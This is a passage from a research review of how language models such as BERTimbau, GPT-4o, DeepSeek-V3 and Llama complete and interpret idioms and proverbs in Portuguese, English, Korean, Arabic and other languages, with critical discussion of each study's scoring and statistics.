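The multilingual model almost never guessed the hidden word. It ranked the correct word first in 11 sentences when the compound's first word was hidden and in 6 when the second was hidden, compared with 66 and 75 for BERTimbau Base. Base began as a copy of the multilingual model, so most of this difference must come from the Brazilian training text and the new token list. The French tests discussed later vary the amount of training text more systematically.

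BERTimbau's scores rise by 13 to 19 points when the right word counts anywhere in its top ten guesses, not just in first place. Wilkens and colleagues observe that most of the gain comes from the second-ranked word, so when BERTimbau's first guess was wrong, its second was often right. It is hard to say that a model lacks an expression when it ranks the right word second out of 30,000. The 54 to 70 sentences in which the right word was not in the top ten are stronger evidence of missing vocabulary.

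A model can also rank the right word first while giving it a low probability. NeuralMind illustrates its model with the sentence *Tinha uma ___ no meio do caminho* ("There was a ___ in the middle of the road"), a line from a famous poem by Carlos Drummond de Andrade. BERTimbau Base ranks the poet's word, *pedra* ("stone"), first with a probability of only 14%, followed by *árvore* ("tree") with 6%. Top-1 accuracy would be the same if the model had given *pedra* 99%.

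### How far chance could move the scores

A different set of sentences would have given somewhat different scores. If the sentences were independent of each other, the usual 95% margin of error for a share p of n items would be

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For p = 0.5 and n = 165, the 95% margin of error is 7.6 percentage points either way. BERTimbau Large's top-1 accuracy of 52.73% would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 45% to 60% on similar sentences.

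The real margin is wider because the 165 sentences contain only 33 compounds. A model that doesn't know *pente fino* will probably fail all five of its sentences, so the later failures add little information. The standard correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of sentences per compound (here 5) and ρ measures how similar the results are for sentences that share a compound, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the margin grows to about 13 points. If ρ is 1, the test effectively has only 33 items and the margin is about 17 points. Wilkens and colleagues don't publish results for each sentence, so ρ is unknown.

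BERTimbau leads the multilingual model by at least 33 points in top-1 accuracy. Even in the worst case, with only 33 independent items, the margin of error for that difference would be about 19 points.

The difference between Base and Large is much less certain. The researchers take it as a sign that larger models learn more expressions. Large leads by 12.7 points when the first word is hidden and by 6.1 points when the second is, but the margin of error for a difference between two scores is about 11 points even if all the sentences are independent. The second lead is well within that margin, and the first would be too if ρ were only slightly above 0.1. Both models filled the same gaps, so a sentence-by-sentence comparison would be more sensitive, but it needs the unpublished results. The models also differ in more than size, since one started from a multilingual model and the other from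 an English one.

### Compounds that neither Portuguese model completed

Wilkens and colleagues list the compounds that neither BERTimbau model could complete. There are eight with the first word hidden and seven with the second word hidden:

- **First word hidden:** *bode expiatório* (scapegoat), *cheiro verde* (a mixture of fresh herbs), *elefante branco* (white elephant), *ovelha negra* (black sheep), *pavio curto* (short fuse), *pente fino* (fine comb, meaning a thorough check), *roleta russa* (Russian roulette) and *saia justa* ("tight skirt", an awkward situation).
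- **Second word hidden:** *bode expiatório*, *gato pingado* (one of a mere handful of people), *longa metragem* (feature film), *nó cego* ("blind knot", a knot that is hard to undo), *olho gordo* ("fat eye", envy), *pente fino* and *vista grossa* (a blind eye, as in turning one).

Only *bode expiatório* and *pente fino* are on both lists. For the other 11 compounds, at least one of the two models could supply one half, but neither could supply the other half. Given *ovelha* ("sheep"), for instance, at least one model supplied *negra* ("black"), but given *negra*, neither supplied *ovelha*. A model that can complete "black sheep" from one side was evidently trained on text containing the phrase. So for most of the listed compounds the failure is partial, and calling the whole expression missing overstates it.

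The researchers don't say how many of a compound's five sentences a model had to complete for the compound to count. A second list, of compounds that Large completed and Base did not, suggests that fewer than five were enough. With the first word hidden, this list has 11 compounds, including *montanha russa* ("Russian mountain", a roller coaster) and *peso morto* (dead weight). Large got 21 more sentences right than Base overall, or about two per listed compound.

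The researchers also report that Large did worse than Base on two compounds, *sangue azul* and *pão duro*, although both are on the list of Large's gains with the first word hidden. This is consistent if Large did worse on the second words, *azul* and *duro*, and better on the first.

### Missing words and missing tokens

A masked model can't fill one gap with a word that its tokenizer splits into pieces. Souza and colleagues always hid whole words when training BERTimbau, so a three-token word left three gap markers. If the compound test replaces such a word with one marker, it may also mislead the model into expecting a one-token word.

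Wilkens and colleagues do not say whether every hidden word is a single token in each model, and other published evidence on the tokenizers is indirect. *BERTugues* (2024), which introduces a later Portuguese BERT, counts how many words three tokenizers split in a set of Portuguese sentence pairs. Multilingual BERT split an average of 7.4 words per pair, BERTimbau 3.8 and the new model 3.0. The paper also reports that about a quarter of BERTimbau's tokens, such as Chinese characters, are unlikely to be useful in Portuguese. That leaves roughly 22,000 that could be, many of them word pieces.

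The multilingual model's very low scores therefore have at least two possible causes, too little Portuguese text and too many split words, and the test can't separate them.

BERTimbau Base and Large use the same token list, and a model can only rank words on its list. Any hidden word that Large ranked in its top ten must therefore be a single token in both models. This covers 108 of the 165 sentences with the first word hidden and 111 with the second, so the tokenizer cannot explain Base's failures on those sentences.

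It is unclear whether the hidden words in the remaining 57 and 54 sentences are split. If all of them are, no BERTimbau model could have got them right, and Large's top-1 accuracy on the gaps it was able to fill would be 87 out of 108 (81%) for first words and 85 out of 111 (77%) for second words, instead of 53% and 52%. This is unlikely, because the failures include everyday words such as *fino* ("thin") and *gordo* ("fat"), which a list of 30,000 tokens could easily contain whole. *Expiatório* and *pingado* are more likely to be split, because they are rarer and the token list came from Wikipedia, where colloquial words are less common than in everyday writing.

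Some misses may also be reasonable answers. In the sentence about the president, *segunda* ("second") instead of *primeira* would make "second-hand news", which is good Portuguese, though an odd thing to announce. Compounds can also be used literally, as *pão duro* could be in a sentence about stale bread. The researchers say they chose sentences at random from search results, but they don't mention screening out literal uses. Nor do they report how native speakers filled the same gaps, so we can't tell how far a score of 52% is below a Brazilian reader's.

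### Why the grammar scores don't compare

Wilkens and colleagues also tested BERTimbau Large on grammar and found it mostly proficient, which makes its compound scores look worse by contrast. The grammar test had 1,231 items in six groups, and a linguist judged more than 12,000 of the model's answers.

| Grammar test | P@1 | P@10 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 100.00% | 54.17% | −45.83 |
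| Verb agreement | 79.56% | 59.55% | −20.01 |
| Impersonal verbs | 98.78% | 86.77% | −12.01 |
| Passive | 86.65% | 78.38% | −8.27 |
| Subject agreement | 83.38% | 75.70% | −7.68 |
| Nominal agreement | 77.53% | 89.67% | +12.14 |

The 54.17% for connectors is a precision at ten, while Large's 67.27% on compounds is an accuracy at ten, so the two figures don't show that the model knows idioms better than it knows "however". On connectors, the model's first answer was always acceptable, so its accuracy at ten would be 100%. Its later answers were worse because few connectors fit any one sentence. For *ora*, which works as one half of a pair ("now this, now that"), only 20% of the ten answers were acceptable.

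Each compound gap has only one accepted word, so P@10 cannot exceed 10%, and Large's acc@10 of 67.27% converts to a P@10 of 6.73%.

Even the first-answer scores measure different things, because P@1 in the grammar test counts any suitable word as correct, while top-1 accuracy on compounds counts only one particular word. P@1 is 77.53% for nominal agreement, where an adjective has to match its noun in gender and number, but it would be much lower if only the adjective in the original sentence were accepted. So the 25-point difference between nominal agreement and compounds doesn't show that BERTimbau is worse at idioms than at grammar.

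The model also did as badly on some grammar tests as it did on compounds. In passive sentences with a feminine singular subject, such as *A escolha foi feita* ("The choice was made"), the participle must also be feminine, and only 17.86% of the model's first answers were acceptable, compared with 95.89% for masculine singular subjects. After *vós*, an old-fashioned plural "you", only 7.69% of first answers fitted. The researchers suggest that rare forms are harder for the model, and rarity in the training text is an equally natural explanation for a missing idiom.

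### Idiomatic or literal: chatbot models on Portuguese and Galician

Later work on Portuguese has mostly moved from filling gaps to interpreting phrases. Laureano De Leon, Tayyar Madabushi and Lee (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multiword Expressions in Multilingual and Code-Switched Contexts*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. They gave each model a sentence and an expression from it, and asked whether the expression was idiomatic or literal there. The sentences came from a 2022 research contest, with 916 in English, 713 in Portuguese and 713 in Galician, a language of north-western Spain closely related to Portuguese.

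The comparison model was XLM-RoBERTa, a much smaller multilingual model related to BERT, further trained on labelled examples of the task. The chatbot models had only the instructions. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, averaged over three wordings of the instructions.

| Model | English | Portuguese | Galician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
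| GPT-3.5 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| XLM-RoBERTa with extra training | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

According to the abstract, GPT-4 failed to outperform the smaller model. By these figures, it did better in English and Galician, much worse in Portuguese, and slightly worse over all three languages together (0.63 to 0.65). All four chatbot models did much better in English than in Portuguese. GPT-4's 0.57 in Portuguese is a poor result, since random answers scored 0.52 on a related set of Portuguese sentences.

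It isn't clear that a vocabulary gap explains this. To label a use correctly as idiomatic or literal, a model has to both know the idiom and understand the sentence, and it can fail at either. Neither BERTimbau model could supply *pavio* in *pavio curto* or *gordo* in *olho gordo*, whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 labelled every sentence with these two compounds correctly. That is weak evidence that the GPT models know the phrases, because a model that calls everything an idiom would do just as well if the test had no literal uses of them.

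Laureano De Leon and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on memorised phrases. In one experiment they had GPT-4 rewrite the sentences in a mixture of two languages (code-switching) while keeping the expression unchanged. One rewritten English sentence begins "Takes about tres años for the last milk tooth to come in", with "milk tooth" left in English. The models were slightly better at telling idioms from literal uses in these sentences. GPT-4's score over all languages rose from 0.634 to 0.640, and the larger Llama's rose from 0.561 to 0.592. The researchers suggest this may be because the models had seen more Spanish than Portuguese or Galician.

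A second task, on English and Portuguese only, gave the opposite result. Models judged whether two sentences meant the same thing, for example one with "swan song" and one with "final performance". With code-switched sentences, GPT-4's score fell from 0.67 to 0.59, and from 0.70 to 0.54 when it had seen worked examples. XLM-RoBERTa's score fell from 0.77 to 0.70. A model rather than bilingual speakers wrote the code-switched sentences, so part of the drop may reflect unnatural text.

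In another experiment, the researchers replaced real expressions with invented ones, such as "living the wrawpths chaumb" for "living the high life", and gave the models the definitions. GPT-4 scored 0.64 on the idiom-or-literal question, compared with 0.54 for random answers. On the question about meaning, no model did clearly better than chance, with the best scoring 0.54 and random answers 0.50. The researchers conclude that the models depend on patterns from their training text. Alternatively, the models may struggle with strings like "wrawpths chaumb" for reasons unrelated to idioms, because tokenizers break them into many meaningless pieces.

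### Proverbs, and idioms that don't exist

Commercial models do far better on Brazilian proverbs. For *BRoverbs*, Almeida, Bonás and Santos (2025) collected 193 proverbs, had GPT-4 write three short stories to illustrate each one, and checked the stories by hand. A model has to match a story to one of five proverbs, or a proverb to one of five stories, so random guessing would score 20%. The six commercial models each averaged between 95% and 97%. Llama 3 8B averaged 61%, scoring 75% when it chose a proverb for a story and 48% when it chose a story for a proverb.

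The way the researchers revised the test could have favoured four of the commercial models. They ran those four first, reviewed the questions that at least one had missed (about 12% of the total), and changed roughly a third of those. The effect was probably small, because the two Claude 3.5 models were not among the four and scored just as well.

Small models trained on Portuguese scored no better than guessing. Tucano 2.4B, trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens of Portuguese, averaged 19%. Curió 1.1B, first trained on English and then on 150 billion tokens of Portuguese, averaged 20%. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the text may have contained too few proverbs or that the models were too small. A shortage of proverbs seems less likely, because BERTimbau learned to complete many rarer phrases from under 3 billion tokens. The test requires a model to read several stories and pick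 a letter, which small models often can't do even if they know the proverbs, so a score at chance is weak evidence of a vocabulary gap.

High scores on interpretation can be misleading too. Cruz (2026), in *Os LLMs compreendem expressões idiomáticas?* ("Do LLMs understand idioms?"), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 105 real Brazilian idioms and 35 that he had made up. Given three worked examples and a sentence using the phrase, the model interpreted all 105 real idioms correctly, but it also explained most of the invented ones. For example, it treated the invented *viajar no ketchup* ("to travel in the ketchup") as a variant of the real *viajar na maionese* ("to travel in the mayonnaise", to talk nonsense), with the same meaning.

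How often the model rejected an invented idiom depended on the instructions. It rejected 6 of 34 when Cruz simply asked what the expression meant, and 11 of 35 with the worked examples. A longer prompt raised this to 22 of 24. It set out six steps, required evidence and told the model to stop if the phrase was not an established idiom. Cruz lost the other 11 answers to a storage error, but the rejection rate would still have been 63% if the model had failed on all of them. The model had no access to the text collections that the prompt told it to consult, so the improvement came from greater caution, not checking.

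The first two prompts made rejection unlikely by presenting every phrase as an existing expression. A person asked what an unfamiliar phrase means might also guess. Still, a test with only the real idioms and the worked examples would have given the model full marks, even though it also explained phrases that no Brazilian uses. Filling a gap makes such a misleadingly high score less likely, because the model has to produce the word that speakers actually use.

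## Six languages: recalling an idiom's last word and choosing its meaning

The Brazilian tests of completion and interpretation used different phrases and mostly different models, so they can't show whether a model that fails to complete an idiom also fails to understand it. Kim and colleagues tested both abilities on idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. The four models they compared often chose the right meaning for idioms whose last word they couldn't supply. Their completion test adapts an English one from *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), which also traced how a model arrives at the missing word.

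### Idioms that leave little room for inference

Haviv and colleagues wanted phrases that a model could complete only from memory. Each phrase had to have one correct last word, whatever text came before the phrase, and predicting that word had to require the whole phrase. "Crying over spilt ___" meets both conditions. A model guessing from meaning could choose wine, water or juice, and neither "crying over" nor "over spilt" is enough to suggest "milk". "It's raining cats and ___" fails the second condition because "cats" is enough to suggest "dogs".

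The team collected English idioms from three existing datasets and a language-teaching website, then filtered them in three steps. It first dropped idioms of fewer than four words, which made up 48.5% of the collection, because a short opening like "break a ___" can continue with "window", "promise" or "heart" as well as "leg". Next it gave four small models fragments of each idiom and dropped the idiom if at least three of them predicted the last word from a fragment, as happened with "go back to the drawing board". Finally, it dropped idioms whose last word was too similar to an earlier one, such as "take it or leave it".

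These steps left 814 idioms, including "make a mountain out of a molehill" and "there's no such thing as a free lunch". The length rule excludes many of the best-known English idioms, such as "kick the bucket" and "spill the beans".

A model got credit if its most probable token was the first token of the missing word. The medium version of GPT-2, an early next-word model from OpenAI, completed 44.7% of the idioms, and the large version completed 48.2%. BERT completed 28.3% (base) and 37.5% (large). Haviv and colleagues treat the idioms a model completes as memorised, but point out that a model may have some memory of a phrase and still rank another word first.

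### How the missing word emerges, layer by layer

GPT-2 and BERT are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers. For each position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers that every layer adds to, and after the last layer it converts the list into a probability for each token. Haviv and colleagues applied the same conversion after every earlier layer to see which word the model would have chosen if it had stopped there.

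When a model completed an idiom correctly, its prediction of the last word developed in two phases. In the lower layers, the word rose from a rank in the thousands to the top of the model's ranking, while its probability stayed close to zero. In GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, this phase lasted until layer 20, where the probability was still below 0.1. In the remaining layers, the probability rose steeply, to an average of more than 0.6 in all four models. For idioms that a model got wrong, and for ordinary snippets of Wikipedia, the probability of its chosen word ended at about 0.2 and the two phases were much less distinct.

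Haviv and colleagues conclude that the early layers retrieve the phrase and the later ones raise the model's confidence in it. They switched off parts of GPT-2 medium while it completed 100 idioms it had memorised, targeting the feed-forward part of each layer, where earlier research had found much of a model's stored knowledge. Removing all but the ten strongest contributions in the first layer changed every answer. The effect shrank quickly over the next nine layers or so, and in the upper layers the same removal lowered the last word's probability but rarely changed the answer.

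This supports early retrieval, though less firmly than it may seem. The team ran the experiment only on memorised idioms, and disabling the first layer would probably spoil any prediction. The contrast between the two groups of idioms is also partly due to how they were sorted, since one contains right answers and the other wrong ones, and models tend to be more confident when they are right. A classifier trained to separate memorised from unmemorised idioms reached 84.0% accuracy with the probabilities from all layers of GPT-2 large, and 83.3% with the final probability alone. The difference was larger for GPT-2 medium, at 84.6% against 79.5%.

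The same analysis shows why idioms are a cleaner test of memory than facts. Haviv and colleagues gave GPT-2 medium 17,855 factual statements from a filtered version of LAMA, and it completed 786 correctly. The two phases appeared again, but in the last two layers the average probability fell from 0.62 to 0.21. In a check of 100 of these statements, 82 had more than one correct continuation among the model's top five. The model spreads its probability because a factual statement can end in several ways, whereas an idiom that meets the two conditions has only one ending.

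### Words and names that models treat as single items

A model that can finish "make a mountain out of a" might store the phrase as a unit, as speakers are thought to do. Two studies looked for such units inside models, mostly by testing words and names that a tokenizer splits into several tokens.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, studied Meta's Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use the numbers a model computes at one position to predict the token there or nearby. Within the early layers, the probes could mostly no longer identify "Star" or "Wars" at the last token of a name like "Star Wars", which didn't happen at most other positions. The same was true at the last token of words split into several pieces. Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into four tokens, none of which is "north"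 or "east". The researchers take this erasure as a sign that the model has replaced the pieces with a representation of the whole.

They then used erasure to search 500 Wikipedia articles for stored items and found about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 and 900 for Llama 3. Llama 3's list includes expressions such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". But the search recovered fewer than 2% of the split words in the articles. Only 44.9% of Llama 2's sequences and 5% of Llama 3's were split words or names, and no reference list exists to show how many of the others are real stored items. Feucht and colleagues give "break a leg" as an example of what a model might store, but they didn't test idioms as a group.

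Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested split words more directly. They copied the numbers Llama 2 7B computed at a word's last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With numbers from the fifth to the seventh layer, the model wrote the complete word in up to 64% of cases, although it had not been trained on such inputs. It failed on 22.6% of the words whichever layer the numbers came from, so this inner list of words seems to have gaps as well.

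These results make it plausible that a model can represent an item as a unit even when its tokenizer has no single token for it, but neither study shows that models do this with idioms. The evidence for idioms is still mainly behavioural, and the last-word test has since become the usual way to collect it in other languages.

### The MIDAS dataset and its five-option question

Kim and colleagues' dataset, MIDAS (Multilingual Idiom Dataset Across Six Languages), contains 64,660 expressions, with between 8,051 (Arabic) and 13,579 (Turkish) per language. The team counts proverbs, sayings and slang as idioms. The expressions come mostly from reference works, such as Wiktionary for English, Duden's dictionary of idioms for German and the national standard dictionary for Korean.

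GPT-4o, or a smaller version of it for English, shortened each entry's definition without seeing the idiom, and native speakers checked the results. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, but the wrong options were shortened the same way as the right one, so style shouldn't have given the answer away.

For the meaning question, a model is given an idiom without context and five definitions. The four wrong options are definitions of other idioms in the same language. A program picks two that are close to the idiom's wording and two that are close to its true meaning. For "kick the bucket", it might choose two definitions that mention kicking or containers and two about illness or endings. The program first discards the closest 1% of candidates to avoid offering a second right answer. The model gets credit only if it chooses the right definition in all three rounds, with the options shuffled.

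All four models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them, so the scores describe the models of that year. The team used two large models, GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, through a company's service (an API). It ran two smaller open models itself, Aya Expanse and Qwen2.5, each with 32 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of idioms for which each model chose the right meaning in all three rounds.

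| Model | English | German | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.13 | 88.08 | 91.44 | 72.72 | 72.85 | 71.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.34 | 83.94 | 95.65 | 55.64 | 75.53 | 62.52 |
| Qwen2.5 | 83.71 | 73.94 | 93.35 | 51.39 | 71.25 | 40.31 |
| Aya Expanse | 81.71 | 71.77 | 75.45 | 49.89 | 65.62 | 48.94 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 score less than a point apart in English but 17 points apart in Korean, so an English-only test would have missed most of the difference between them.

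Kim and colleagues attribute the lower scores in Korean, Arabic and Turkish to the smaller amount of training text in these languages. The choice of idioms may also contribute. The Korean dictionary might contain more rare or dated entries than Wiktionary, and the native speakers checked the definitions but not whether ordinary people know the idioms. Without scores from native speakers on the same questions, we can't tell how much of the gap between 91% in English and 73% in Korean reflects a difference in vocabulary.

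### Who recalls the last word

For the completion test, the team filtered its idioms much as Haviv and colleagues had. It required at least four words in English, German and Chinese and at least three in the other languages. Far fewer idioms remained. In English, about 2,100 to 2,500 of 9,766 were left, depending on the model. The next table shows the percentage of the remaining idioms that each model completed.

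| Model | English | German | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.18 | 49.53 | 70.26 | 26.13 | 27.25 | 35.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.83 | 59.28 | 89.51 | 31.06 | 29.45 | 45.82 |
| Qwen2.5 | 73.72 | 45.27 | 77.97 | 31.61 | 29.87 | 22.28 |
| Aya Expanse | 80.36 | 56.43 | 92.95 | 36.59 | 30.54 | 32.66 |

The models rank in nearly opposite order on recall and meaning. GPT-4o scores best on meaning in four of the six languages and worst on recall in four. Aya Expanse scores worst on meaning in five languages and best on recall in four. Kim and colleagues infer that larger models may not memorise more idioms, but this should be checked against how they scored recall, because they used two rules.

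Aya Expanse and Qwen2.5 got credit if the right first token was among their five most probable, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got credit if any of five answers began with that token. The team set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0. At that setting a model gives its most probable answer nearly every time, so five answers amount to little more than one. Aya Expanse and Qwen2.5 were therefore scored on something close to accuracy at five, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on something close to top-1 accuracy, which is stricter. In the Brazilian test, BERTimbau gained 13 to 19 points when the scoring moved from first place to the first ten. Even half that gain here would make up much of GPT-4o's deficit in English, where it is 6.5 points behind Qwen2.5 and 13 behind Aya Expanse.

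The filter also affects the comparison between models. Haviv and colleagues removed the same idioms for every model, but Kim's team filtered separately for each model, removing the idioms it could complete both from the full phrase and from the phrase's last one to four tokens. A model that can complete an idiom very easily may need only those last few tokens, in which case the filter removes one of its successes and lowers its percentage. GPT-4o had the fewest idioms left after filtering in five of the six languages.

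We can undo this effect by counting failures, which the filter doesn't remove. GPT-4o missed 32.82% of its 2,114 English idioms, or about 694. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-V3 missed 679, Qwen2.5 669 and Aya Expanse 459. These counts are comparable because the other filters don't depend on the model, so all four models started from the same pool. The first three missed nearly the same number. In Korean, GPT-4o missed about 4,950 idioms and Qwen2.5 about 4,890. The recall table therefore gives little reason to think that GPT-4o had learned fewer English or Korean idioms than Qwen2.5, especially since Qwen2.5 had the easier scoring rule.

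The scoring rule doesn't explain all the differences between models, because DeepSeek-V3 was scored by the same rule as GPT-4o and recalled more last words in all six languages. In Chinese, it had about 680 misses to GPT-4o's 2,020. Yet GPT-4o was better at choosing meanings in four languages. In Korean, it scored 17 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on choosing meanings and 5 points lower on recalling last words. GPT-4o may be better at working out meanings, or at the multiple-choice format. It may also be worse at continuing a bare phrase, because its training as a chatbot rewards answering people rather than finishing their sentences. Kim and colleagues found that the models they reached by API tended to add unnecessary text, so they had to instruct them to act as a "next-word prediction engine".

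### Understanding idioms that a model can't complete

The most important comparison for vocabulary gaps is within each model, where the scoring rule stays the same. For each model and language, Kim and colleagues sampled equal numbers of recalled and unrecalled idioms (731 of each for GPT-4o and 681 of each for DeepSeek-V3) and compared how often the model chose the right meaning. The figures are percentages.

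| Language | GPT-4o, recalled | GPT-4o, unrecalled | DeepSeek-V3, recalled | DeepSeek-V3, unrecalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.44 | 90.42 | 95.74 | 91.04 |
| German | 92.20 | 85.64 | 86.49 | 77.39 |
| Chinese | 93.43 | 80.03 | 96.92 | 93.10 |
| Korean | 83.31 | 72.91 | 67.11 | 54.33 |
| Arabic | 80.98 | 73.87 | 81.94 | 69.02 |
| Turkish | 85.91 | 72.37 | 73.86 | 60.65 |

In every language, every model was better at choosing the meaning of idioms whose last word it had recalled. The difference ranged from 3.8 points (DeepSeek-V3 in Chinese) to 15.8 points (Qwen2.5 in English) and was always statistically significant. Kim and colleagues describe this as an effect of memorisation on understanding, but it could equally come from frequency. A model has more chances to learn both the last word and the meaning of a common idiom, so the two abilities would go together even if neither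 helped the other.

GPT-4o failed to complete 65% of the Turkish idioms, but it chose the right meaning for 72% of those. Counting every failed completion as a vocabulary gap would therefore overstate the gap. It failed both tests on about 18% of the idioms (0.649 × 0.276). The same calculation gives 20% for GPT-4o in Korean, 3% in English and 31% for DeepSeek-V3 in Korean.

Those smaller figures are a better estimate of what a model doesn't know at all. But choosing a definition is easier than supplying a word, and a model can sometimes choose correctly without having seen the idiom before. Kim's team looked at three things that could help a model infer the meaning.

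### Transparent wording, example sentences and reasoning

An idiom's own wording may help models answer. The team had each model read the idioms' meanings and then rate the idioms from 1 (opaque) to 5 (fully compositional). In all 24 combinations of model and language, the idioms a model had answered correctly got higher average ratings than those it had missed. For GPT-4o in English, the averages were 2.69 and 2.09. We would expect this if models work out some meanings from the words.

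The ratings are a weak measure, however, because the models that took the test also supplied them. A model may rate an idiom as more transparent if it has already learned it, just as people find the link between words and meaning more obvious in hindsight. The ratings also varied by model. Korean idioms averaged 1.38 from Qwen2.5 and 2.97 from Aya Expanse. As a check, the team had the models rate 111 transparent English compounds such as "police court", and the averages were between 4.58 and 4.97. This shows the models can tell a transparent phrase from a typical idiom, but not that they rate idioms reliably.

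Example sentences helped much more. Kim and colleagues repeated the meaning question for about 3,700 idioms per language, adding a sentence that used the idiom. They left out Arabic because the dictionary had no examples for it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.24% to 90.72% in Turkish, from 75.93% to 92.42% in Korean, and from 91.53% to 95.22% in English, where it had less room to improve. Aya Expanse's accuracy in Korean rose from 52.78% to 82.81%.

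A large rise of this kind means that the model didn't have the meaning ready but could recover it from the surrounding text. Failure to complete an idiom was at most weakly linked to a larger gain from context. The strongest correlation was about 0.07, and in several languages there was no reliable link.

Reasoning gave mixed results. Asking Qwen2.5 to think step by step in the idiom's language raised its scores in Korean and Turkish but lowered them in the other four languages. Scores fell most in Arabic, where the model sometimes switched to Chinese or refused to answer. Reasoning in English worked better than reasoning in the idiom's language everywhere except in Chinese, but in English, German and Chinese it was still worse than answering immediately. QwQ, a version of Qwen2.5 trained further to reason, did best in all six languages when it was allowed to think. A different reasoning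 model built on Qwen2.5 scored lower than the original in five of the six. Kim and colleagues suspect that reasoning training can make a model forget other knowledge. If so, thinking longer can help a model combine clues, but it can't supply an idiom that the model never learned or has forgotten.

The team also tested whether models could use idioms they didn't understand. They took Korean and Turkish idioms that Aya Expanse or Qwen2.5 had got wrong in all three rounds, roughly 1,000 to 1,400 per model and language, and asked the model to write a sentence with each. For a Korean idiom that means "to take one's first steps", said of a toddler, Aya Expanse wrote about a woman walking carefully around snow that had piled up on the floor. Given the meaning, it wrote about the family's youngest child starting to walk. Overall, both models wrote better sentences in both languages when the prompt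 included the meaning. GPT-4o graded the sentences, and its grades correlated with those of human judges at 0.78 when its prompt gave the meaning and 0.13 when it didn't. Any study that uses a model to grade idioms in these languages without supplying their meanings therefore also measures the grader's vocabulary.

### Arabic: proverbs without their last word

The gap between completing a proverb and understanding it is widest in Arabic. In *Beyond Understanding*, Attia, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models, including two from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They removed the last word from 198 proverbs from 20 varieties of Arabic and from 394 English proverbs, and asked the models to supply it. Separately, the models chose between a right and a wrong explanation of each proverb. The figures are percentages.

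| Model | Last word, English | Last word, Arabic | Meaning, English | Meaning, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.91 | 36.36 | 95.43 | 98.48 |
| GPT-4o | 93.40 | 28.79 | 96.19 | 97.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.82 | 22.73 | 88.32 | 95.96 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 71.07 | 13.64 | 93.40 | 89.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.56 | 7.07 | 92.39 | 89.90 |
| Average of all 22 | 75.43 | 10.65 | 90.86 | 86.57 |

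On average, the models scored 65 points lower in Arabic at supplying the last word and 4 points lower at choosing the meaning. Attia and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised few Arabic proverbs but can still work out the meanings by reasoning. The study's six models built mainly for Arabic averaged 6.7% at supplying the last word, compared with 5.5% for the ten open multilingual models.

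The completion scores may be too low because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling and a proverb can exist in several regional versions. This hardly explains an average of 11%, but it may explain part of the gap with English.

The meaning scores overstate how well the models know the idioms. Guessing between two options earns 50%, and the models strongly preferred whichever explanation came first. In a check on 17 of the models, average accuracy was 91.95% when the right explanation was first and 79.65% when it was second. Mistral 7B fell from 92.93% to 24.75%, so it was mostly choosing by position. For the main results, the team put the options in random order. This evens out the advantage across questions, but models can still get answers right by position alone. The team could have detected this with Kim and colleagues' three rounds.

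Attia's team also built Kinayat, a dataset of 325 Egyptian Arabic idioms from a 1949 book. The team left them out of the last-word test because they average under three words. On the two-option meaning question, models averaged 76.29% on Kinayat, 10 points lower than on the Arabic proverbs. Some of the idioms may be out of date, so younger Egyptians might get them wrong too.

The researchers also tested use on 150 of the more familiar idioms, giving models an Egyptian Arabic sentence with a gap and asking which of two idioms belonged in it. Models averaged 64.45%, compared with 78.52% for choosing the meaning of the same idioms and 89.18% when the meaning question included an example sentence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85.33% on use and 95.33% on meaning. Evidently, even the best models in the study can choose an idiom's meaning correctly and still fail to identify where it fits. The sentences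 are partly artificial, since GPT-4.1 drafted all of them, though a native speaker revised or replaced 77 of the 150.

### Learning an expression from the prompt

Completion tests measure what a model retained from training, whereas in the experiments with example sentences the models learned part of a meaning while answering. Bonial and colleagues separated retained knowledge from this kind of learning by inventing expressions that could not have appeared in the training data. One was "to wink at Pringles", meaning to indulge briefly in something fun or frivolous. The prompt gave the definition and one example of use, and GPT-4o then had to interpret a new sentence, "I'm so stressed, I need to wink at a lot more than Pringles."

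GPT-4o correctly interpreted new uses of all ten invented expressions, even when the wording had changed. Because the model had a definition as well as the example, this shows that it can apply a meaning flexibly but does not show whether it can work one out from a single use.

The researchers then wrote ten questions that each combined two or more of the expressions. One used "dance with the deer", for having a deep conversation, and "drown the cables", for letting communication break down. It asked whether people whose cables were dry were likely to be dancing with different species of deer. GPT-4o answered seven of the ten acceptably, and OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, answered six. GPT-4o's answers also changed when the researchers varied the prompt slightly.

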